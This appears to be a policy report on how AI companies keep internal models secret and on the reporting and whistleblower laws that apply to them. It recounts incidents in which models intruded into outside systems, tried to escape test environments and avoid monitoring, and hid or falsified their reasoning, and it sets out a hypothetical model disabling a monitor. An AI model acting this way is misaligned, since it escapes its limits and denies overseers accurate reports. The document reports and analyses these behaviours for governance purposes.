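OpenAI told Reuters that the German case was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in a report about it. The company said it had disclosed relevant incidents and acted in good faith. That explains why the technical report left out the German case, but not why the public first heard of the wiki from volunteers. Alex Bores, a New York State legislator, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering questions from the EU, according to Fortune (2026).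 OpenAI told ITPro that its investigation was continuing and that the Hugging Face intrusion remained the most serious case (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

### Tens of thousands of incidents under review

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents included attempts to bypass restrictions, escape test environments and avoid monitoring. Mills cited unnamed sources, who said many of the incidents were not yet public.

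The total combines successful and unsuccessful attempts, and some came from tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave. Most had not caused any known harm outside the companies. It is also unclear how many test runs the total covers. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents. In one set of tests that could not be solved legitimately, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to get out of its environment in 1.5 per cent of runs. At that rate, a company would need more than 1.3 million runs to record 20,000 attempts.

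The number is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the models are, but better evidence of how little the public had heard, because the two companies had by then described only a few incidents in detail. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. It also paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company's review had been slower than it would have liked.

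### The reported military use of Claude

Governments can also use AI models without telling the public. In February 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the US military had used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and officials had not previously disclosed the use. The military reportedly had access to Claude through Palantir. Anthropic would not say whether Claude had been used in any particular operation.

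The report made the use of Claude a shallow secret, since outsiders now knew about it but still could not tell what Claude had contributed to the operation. The case is closer to commercial spyware than to internal deployment, because one organisation built the tool and another used it in secret. Even a complete record of what happens inside Anthropic might therefore not reveal every sensitive use of its models. Microsoft similarly lacked a full view of how its cloud service was being used when Unit 8200 stored recordings of phone calls on it.

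### How far the comparison with surveillance tools holds

Surveillance tools are a good guide to how AI companies can keep a model secret, but a poorer guide to how outsiders might discover it. In both fields, only a few organisations control the technology, and they have strategic reasons to keep it secret. State agencies fear that suspects will evade their tools, while AI companies fear that rivals will copy their models.

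In both fields, those supposed to supervise the technology depend on what its operators tell them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had no investigators of its own, and learned from the government that the government had misled it. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research examined the behaviour of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face intrusion, but by arrangement with the company. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan had just published a paper with senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, so he is not a hostile critic of the industry.

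Supervisors may be misinformed even when the operator is honest. The NSA told its court that nobody at the agency had a complete technical understanding of the phone-records system. Anthropic did not know that its test environment was connected to the internet, and OpenAI's incident managers did not realise that what their colleagues had seen was significant. Before 23 July 2026, an Anthropic employee answering a regulator truthfully might well have said that no model had attacked an outside organisation. A duty to report honestly would have revealed those incidents only if it also required the company to search its records.

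The comparison is weaker when it comes to exposure. Surveillance is directed at people outside the organisation, and some of them can find evidence or go to court. Daniel Rigmaiden searched his case file, Ahmed Mansoor forwarded the suspicious messages on his phone, and WhatsApp sued NSO Group. Hugging Face could likewise investigate because the agents had acted on its servers. A model that writes code or produces training data inside the company may never touch anything belonging to an outsider, and public-records laws do not cover its developer.

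A police force gains little by advertising a secret tool, but an AI company can attract customers, investors and staff by showing that its next model is better than anyone else's. AI companies therefore tend to reveal that a model exists and how capable it is. They have less reason to reveal how closely people supervise the model or how often it fails, although Anthropic did publish some of this information about Mythos Preview. They also have little commercial reason to reveal a model they never meant to sell, such as OpenAI's research prototype.

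A defender of the companies could object that the comparison is unfair, because secret surveillance intrudes on particular people, whereas a company that runs its own software on its own computers usually harms nobody and owes strangers no explanation. This is a good reason not to treat every internal use as suspicious. It is less convincing for the most capable models, since organisations uninvolved in the tests had to deal with the intrusions. The incidents are a stronger reason to disclose dangerous tests and serious failures than to publish a list of everything staff do with AI.

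### Which cases would have stayed hidden

The cases differ in how much their exposure depended on something going wrong.

| Case | Earliest known date (2026) | First public account | Immediate cause of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of Claude Mythos | 24 February | Model's existence, 26 March; internal use, 7 April | Badly configured data store, then Anthropic's own documents |
| OpenAI's research prototype | Late June | 21 July | Intrusion at Hugging Face |
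| Three intrusions by Anthropic's models | April | 30 July | Review prompted by OpenAI's announcement |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in a fourth incident | January | By 10 September | Anthropic's larger review |
| Agents' messages on DseWiki | May | 4 September | Search by independent researchers |

The public would almost certainly have learned about Claude Mythos without the leak, which came only twelve days before Anthropic's formal announcement. Anthropic would probably also have described its internal use of the model, since it did so in its launch documents. OpenAI also chose to announce the experimental model it had tested on the Mathematical Olympiad problems.

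OpenAI's research prototype would probably have stayed hidden, because OpenAI did not intend to release it, few staff used it, and the company had dealt with two earlier alerts without telling the public. The related model that caused trouble inside OpenAI's own systems on 19 July would have been even harder to discover. It became known only because OpenAI was writing a report about Hugging Face.

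The same is true of the internal research model in Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic began its review because of an announcement by OpenAI, which OpenAI made because Hugging Face had noticed a break-in by OpenAI's agents. If Hugging Face had been as unaware as the two organisations that Anthropic first reached, both AI companies' incidents might have remained unknown for much longer. Employees might still have spoken out, since some were already worried about unreleased models.

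Nearly all of these failures happened while agents were taking tests, and in several tests the agents had instructions to hack something. Agents in such tests are unusually likely to leave traces on other people's computers. A model that improves a company's training software has much less reason to contact an outside system, even if it makes serious mistakes. None of the accidents and intrusions of 2026 revealed a model doing that kind of work. The public knows about such work mainly from the companies' own descriptions, such as Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview.

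## What reporting laws can reveal about internal AI use

Anthropic decided for itself what to publish about its staff's use of Mythos Preview. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have passed laws that leave AI companies less choice. All three laws require developers of the most capable models to report certain risks and accidents, and each applies at least partly before a model reaches customers.

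| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million | Nearly the same developers, if they build or run models in New York | Developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 operations, unless they get a waiver |
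| Routine reports on internal use | Summary of risk assessments every three months | The same, plus registration every two years | A general safety framework; a detailed report only for a model "placed on the market" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Deadline after an accident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
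| Outside check on the reports | None | None | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |

### Confidential summaries in California

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, even if the company hasn't released anything. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, such as AI-run cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. The framework must cover risks from internal use. The company's commitments in it are binding, and the state can fine the company up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with revenue above $500 million, each fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

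The main source of information about internal models is a summary that large developers must send to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. It covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer tells the office in writing.

An earlier draft of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal use, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. According to a later analysis for the Legislature, legislators dropped this requirement, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made the summaries confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether California has questioned any summaries it has received, or what it has learned from them.

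Under the law, a company should also review its risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff who use the model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on its work. If twenty researchers let a model run experiments day and night, their use might count as extensive by hours but not by number of staff. The quarterly summaries are not limited to extensive use, but a company that decides its use is not extensive may carry out no new assessment, and then it has nothing new to summarise.

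Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, theft of a model or loss of control over one qualifies only if somebody is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also qualifies, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. Kodama and Chen add that deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

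This list is narrow enough to miss serious events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI might have had to report the intrusion as deception, because the test was meant to measure hacking and not dishonesty, but only if it concluded that its agents had deceived it. The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic's models entered an outside organisation's systems in April 2026, and the company found out in July.

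Members of the public can also use the state's reporting mechanism, according to CalMatters. That may help when an AI agent damages someone else's computers, but outsiders have no way of knowing what happens on the company's own computers.

### Registration and faster reports in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed considerably after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). By then she had agreed with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New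 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or run a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. California has no such register. RAISE also gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. But Kwon and Casper note that RAISE, unlike California's SB 53, does not protect whistleblowers.

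The quarterly summaries are much like California's, but a New York developer needs the department's agreement to use another schedule, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but must describe and justify what they removed. They must also keep the full text for five years, which could help an investigator later even though nobody reads it at the time. Fines are again limited to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

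RAISE contains the same undefined phrase about extensive internal use. The department has broad powers to make rules under the Act, so it may be able to define the phrase before companies adopt their own definitions.

Both states let developers decide which changes to a model are large enough to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January and then retrains it a little every day, connecting it to more of the company's tools. By March the model may be far more capable, even though the company considered each change trivial. The next quarterly summary need not include the test results that would show the model's new capabilities.

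Illinois may go further than SB 53 and RAISE, neither of which requires yearly audits by outsiders. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, describes an Illinois AI safety act that provides for such audits and includes development as well as deployment among its triggers.

### Whether EU law covers a model that nobody can buy

The EU's AI Act has a lower computing threshold and larger fines than the American laws, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers internal models. The Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines a model with other parts such as tools and an interface. Under Article 2(1)(a), it applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them "into service". Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use, which describes internal deployment well. But the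 duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks apply to models, and for general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing them on the market.

Those who think internal models are exempt start from that difference. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that developers' duties begin when a model is placed on the market. The recital also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider?* therefore answers "Generally, no" to the question of whether the Act covers purely internal models.

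The best argument for the opposite view comes from the same recital. If a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that this covers most internal deployment of frontier models. A model that writes and runs code needs access to files, tools and computers, so it is usually part of a system by the time staff rely on it. Pistillo adds that exempting such models would be strange, because the Act would then cover a company's weaker, specialised internal systems but not its most powerful ones.

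Pistillo also suggests that using a model in one's own business might count as placing it on the market, but concedes that this stretches the ordinary meaning of the words. He cites European Commission guidelines that list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. But the fuller version reported by the law firm Freshfields covers only internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

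Whether a model is exempt therefore depends largely on what it does. A model that only drafts staff newsletters is probably exempt, but one that screens job applicants affects their rights. A model that writes most of the code for the company's next product looks essential to that product, although the company could argue that its engineers would have built it without the model. Judges can use a recital to interpret the Act but not to override its articles, so neither side can rely on Recital 97 alone.

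Two further exemptions concern research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes into service, so a model still in laboratory tests is probably outside the Act. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for "scientific research and development". An AI company might claim that all its internal work qualifies. Pistillo replies that Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately, and draws the distinction from EU chemicals law. That law defines scientific research as controlled work on a laboratory scale, and puts developing a product or improving its manufacture in a separate category. By analogy, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but a model that speeds up the development of commercial models would not.

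The chemicals comparison is sensible but not compelling, because a company could instead cite EU data protection law, which interprets scientific research broadly to include technological development and privately funded work.

Whether the Act applies also depends on location, because it refers to own use "in the Union", to users based there and to output used there. A developer with engineers in Dublin who work with the model would struggle to argue that none of these applies. One that kept the model and everything it produced in California would have a better case.

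Pistillo's reading is more persuasive for models that do a large share of a company's engineering. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house. Which reading applies determines how much officials see. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the Act, and Kwon and Casper explain that companies following it must give the AI Office a detailed report on each model they place on the market. For other models, the office mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures.

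The Code also requires companies to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. They have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, and must show another way that it complies with the Act.

### The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

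The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm received extra questions.

The Commission made more pointed requests after the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents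 there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about claims that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. For a company with sales of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, far more than a single fine in California or New York.

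Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the companies might still have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. A Commission case on that basis could help settle how far the Act applies to unreleased models.

The requests can give officials details that the companies left out of their public reports. But the Commission started making them after Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced the intrusions. The episode shows that it can follow up a known incident, but is little evidence that it could detect one that nobody had announced. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell say the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test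 results.

### The circularity argument

Kwon and Casper think regulators face a more basic problem than false declarations, because they may be unable to start asking questions. Their argument has four steps:

1. A regulator can demand information only from companies, and about models, that the law covers.
2. Whether the law covers a model depends on facts such as how much computing went into its training, what it can do and how staff use it.
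3. If a company uses the model only internally, no customers, rivals or independent testers can supply those facts.
4. The regulator cannot force the company to supply them until it has established that the law applies.

The regulator is then stuck unless the company volunteers the information, an employee speaks out or something goes wrong in public.

The argument is strongest against the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the US bill that would let officials demand code, data and models, though they would first have to know whom to ask. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access. Kwon and Casper conclude that a developer could break the law for years with an internal model and face no practical consequence.

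Registration removes much of the difficulty, because the regulator knows which companies the law covers before it knows anything about their models. With the right powers, it could ask a registered developer to list every model its staff had used in the past three months. Kwon and Casper accept that New York's register helps, but object that it lists developers and not their internal models, so officials would still not know what to request. Officials can ask a general question without knowing about specific models, however. Martinez's request to the Atlanta police was similarly general, and it brought Clearview to light only because it covered "any other company".

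Officials do not need a register to identify OpenAI or Google, which sell well-known products. A register would be most useful for finding a company that had trained a powerful model but sold nothing. Such a company could also avoid registering most easily, and most of SB 53 would not apply to it without $500 million in revenue.

Computing thresholds weaken the argument in another way. They require a company to report as soon as it passes a certain amount of training, even if the regulator doesn't yet know about the model. Under the EU Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that its model has reached the threshold, according to WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It can then argue that the model does not pose the risks the threshold is meant to catch. Whether this duty covers internal models,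 however, depends on how the dispute over Recital 97 is resolved.

A threshold also reveals little about how a company uses a model. OpenAI's research prototype was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, so a rule based on training might well have treated the two alike. Kwon and Casper suggest also counting the computing a company uses to run a model. That figure would be harder to manipulate than a company's own description of its work, but a large total might come from a harmless task.

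The argument therefore fails to show that regulators can never begin, because laws can bind large developers before any official asks a question. Its third step still holds, because a regulator that has only the company's answers cannot tell whether they leave out a model. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had full authority over the NSA's phone-records programme and still received false descriptions of it. Kwon and Casper propose that companies submit the test data behind their summaries and be banned from releasing products until their internal models comply. The data would make a misleading summary easier to spot, but only for models that the company had reported.

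### What companies could disclose

SB 53 and RAISE say little about what a useful summary should contain. Charnock and colleagues have drawn up a list of questions for companies to answer, which covers the following points:

| Subject | Information requested |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones; how far ahead they are in areas such as hacking; their scores on tests of AI research skills; their share of the company's internal computing |
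| Use | Which tasks they do; how long they work without human direction; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how |
| Safeguards | What monitoring and controls are in place; whether staff have tried to defeat them; how the models score on tests for misbehaviour and for how easily people can monitor them |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden; what rules staff follow; which behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond; how often it reviews its practices; who has access |

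Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report whenever their internal AI use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. If that is too demanding, they suggest starting with four items: the behaviour a company watches for and its planned response, how far internal models are ahead of public ones, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to the training process that human experts review.

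The last item is especially useful because it requires a number. A company that reports 90 per cent in March and 40 per cent in June has handed much of its work to machines, whatever general assurances it gives. But none of the four items would require a company to say how many internal models it has. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number and duration of active deployments, but gave both a lower priority. That is reasonable for judging the safety of a known model, but a complete list would help more than a description of safeguards in finding an unknown one.

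Companies may object that such answers would reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues reply that a company could publish broad categories or percentages, delay publishing some facts, and give the rest to regulators or to reviewers bound by NDAs. This would protect most commercial secrets, since a rival learns little from being told that a model writes code. But a sudden jump in a published percentage might reveal a new project.

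Security is a better reason for withholding information. Charnock and colleagues propose sharing details of a company's monitoring only through secure channels, so that intruders and models can't use them to evade it. They also point out that outside scrutiny can improve security. With confidential access, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. He could not have done this from a public summary.

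A third worry is that rivals may copy a developer that reports moving half its computing to internal AI research, which could speed up the race between them. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that companies give such figures only to regulators or trusted reviewers when publication could have this effect. The public would then not learn about a shift that could affect how soon much more powerful models arrive.

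Requiring developers to publish every weakness they find can also discourage them from searching carefully. Confidential reviews reduce this effect but cannot remove it, because a regulator may still act on what it reads. Minimum standards for the tests would help more, since a company could not then avoid bad results by choosing an easy test.

### A model used for four months and never released

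Suppose a large developer in San Francisco, with staff in New York and Dublin, trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice. On 1 February 2027, its engineers start using the model to write training software for a future product. They stop on 31 May, and the developer never releases the model. It sends its quarterly summaries on the last day of March, June, September and December.

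| Rule | What officials would receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A summary of risks from internal use, perhaps without the model's name | 31 March and 30 June |
| RAISE Act | The company's registration, then a similar summary | Before the model runs in New York; 31 March and 30 June |
| EU rules, if the model counts as placed on the market | Notice that it passed the computing threshold, and a detailed report | Within two weeks of the company's discovering that it passed the threshold; report due by about 1 February |
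| EU rules, if it does not | The company's general safety framework | Already on file |
| Proposed US Risk Evaluation Act | Code, data and the model itself, if officials ask | No fixed date |
| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | Answers about the model's abilities, tasks and supervision, with a public summary | At the first significant change, or by 2 May |

The March summaries would reach officials about halfway through the four months, and the June summaries would arrive a month after the engineers had stopped using the model. If the company had arranged to report every six months instead, officials might receive nothing until the model was out of use. No law in force would require the company to announce the model publicly, because the states require public reports on new models only when someone outside the company gets access.

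An accident would lead to earlier reporting. Suppose that on 10 April, during ordinary work, the model switches off a monitoring tool and hides what it has done, and that engineers notice on 20 April. If this counts as a critical safety incident, the company would have to report it to California by 5 May and to New York by about 23 April. It would also have to tell the AI Office by about 25 April if the Act covers the model and the event qualifies as a serious cybersecurity breach. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so it would never start if the engineers didn't notice.

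## Staff disclosures at AI companies

If a company left a model out of its reports to officials, the engineers who had used it would be the most likely to know. Insiders exposed the NSA's largest programmes when outsiders had almost no way to find them. AI companies try to prevent such disclosures mainly through contracts, and until 2024 OpenAI's contracts could cost departing employees money they had already earned.

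### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 *Vox* revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the equity he stood to lose was worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

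Former employees who signed the agreement could not disclose that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee's silence was due to the agreement. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause allowing it to do so. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

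On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces the text. The signatories asked companies to drop bans on criticism about risks, to allow open criticism that did not reveal trade secrets, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet regulated.

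A second dispute followed in July, when insiders complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such disclosures, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

### What the contracts still forbid

OpenAI released former employees from their agreements not to criticise the company, but not from their duty to keep its information confidential. That duty would normally cover the existence of an unreleased model and the work staff give it. A former employee could therefore be sued for revealing, for example, that OpenAI was using an unreleased model to write its training software.

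| Term | Erie County's agreement with the FBI | OpenAI's exit agreement until May 2024 | Confidentiality terms that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must keep quiet | The sheriff's office and, through it, local prosecutors | Each departing employee who signed | Current and former employees |
| What they may tell a court | Only the results, unless the FBI approves, even under a court order | Whatever a court orders, since a private contract cannot override it | The same |
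| What they may tell officials | The office must alert the FBI to questions from legislators | Insiders said they needed permission; OpenAI denied it | Suspected breaches of the law |
| What they may tell the public | Nothing about buying or using the device | No criticism, and nothing about the agreement | Criticism, but no confidential facts |
| Main penalty | The FBI can ask for a prosecution to be dropped | Loss of vested equity | Dismissal or a lawsuit |

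The police agreement put criminal cases at risk, whereas under OpenAI's the person who spoke could lose personal wealth. The police agreement was also easier to expose, because a public body held a copy and the NYCLU could sue for it. It was worse in one respect, because it told officers to withhold information from judges. An AI company can't lawfully tell its staff to do that, but judges rarely have a reason to ask about its internal models.

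US law limits companies' power to enforce secrecy. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. Companies also cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, about a possible breach of securities law. However, *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, says the SEC now gives less priority to enforcing that rule. An employee could use the SEC route if a company had misled investors about an internal model, but not merely because it had kept the model secret.

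Contracts can also discourage people who have already spoken. After the former Facebook executive Sarah Wynn-Williams published a book criticizing the company, its owner, Meta, enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting the book. Transformer reported in late 2025 that the restriction was still in force.

### Whom the law protects

Several laws forbid companies to punish staff for certain disclosures, and another is before the US Congress.

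| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees in the state | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | Any government or law enforcement agency, or people in the company with power to act |
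| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Workers whose contracts are under EU law | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with power to act |

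The special protection in SB 53 is narrow. According to FindLaw, the statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of the listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but may struggle to connect an unreviewed coding project to harm on that scale.

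The definition of a covered employee also leaves out many likely witnesses. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour is probably covered, but an engineer who uses them to write software probably isn't. SB 1047, a similar bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly. Coverage may also depend on job titles, which companies can change. Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on safety or on preparing for advanced AI, according to The Next Web. Someone who moves from such a team to product work may lose this protection despite still knowing a great deal.

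Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, with monthly updates on any investigation, as Kodama and Chen explain. This could help a worried researcher reach senior managers, but it won't inform outsiders if those managers already know about the AI use and want to hide it.

The EU offers staff a more direct route. Its AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, but the EU's whistleblower directive did not cover people who report breaches of the AI Act until 2 August 2026. The directive can also protect people who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act on a report or if the danger is imminent. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have also promised not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about large-scale risks from their models, even if those risks involve no breach of the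 law.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect whistleblowers nationwide. An employee who suffered retaliation would be entitled to reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. They could complain to the Secretary of Labor and go to court if there was no final decision within 180 days. No contract could remove these rights. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill with support from both parties on 15 May 2025. His office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had urged the responsible committee to support it. The office also argued that restrictive agreements were deterring staff from approaching the government. As of June 2026 the committee had taken no action, according to Legisletter's page on the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

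### Dangerous or undisclosed uses that break no law

A hypothetical engineer in San Francisco learns that her company has used an unreleased model for three months to rewrite its training software, and that people check very little of the work. Nobody has been hurt. The company has made no public promise about checking such code, and it has done no new risk assessment, so it has nothing to summarise for the state. She is not responsible for managing risk.

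California's general law would protect her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking a law or regulation. Her job would exclude her from SB 53's special protection. SB 53 would protect a colleague on the safety team who reported the same facts, but only if the colleague had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Neither provision would protect either of them if they told a newspaper.

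The gap narrows when a company has made promises. SB 53 makes a large developer's published safety framework binding, so any California employee can report a breach to a government agency. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company had promised that an expert would review every change to its training software, the engineer could report changes that no expert had reviewed, though a vague framework would give her less to report.

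Protection also depends on location. New York's general whistleblower law covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety even if they break no law, so a colleague in the company's New York office might have better protection than the engineer in San Francisco. The federal bill would extend a similar standard to the whole country. But Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, told Transformer that a public-health standard might not clearly include risks such as AI's power to persuade people.

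Neither standard would protect someone who reported a use merely because it was secret. A company may well be entitled to keep a harmless, legal internal use private. But an employee may know that a new model is in use without knowing whether it is dangerous, and a law that requires evidence of danger offers that employee little help.

### Which companies publish their whistleblowing policies

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its agreements. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to do so. Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, did not answer questions about publishing theirs.

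A published policy may still give staff little reassurance. Transformer criticised OpenAI's policy for having few specific guarantees and for sending complaints through the legal team, which would also defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason.

Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, wants companies to publish statistics on how many complaints they receive and what happens to them, which could show whether anyone uses the complaint channels. OpenAI had not agreed to do this. One AI company, which Koch did not name, responded to his group's campaign with a legal demand to stop.

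Internal channels matter because most people try them first. About three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had initially raised their concerns at work. The NSA veterans who complained about Trailblazer also began with official channels, and the FBI later searched their homes.

### What employees revealed in 2026

In November 2026, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it that would satisfy human monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or train new ones at all.

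OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies quoted, neither company denied having models it was struggling to make safe.

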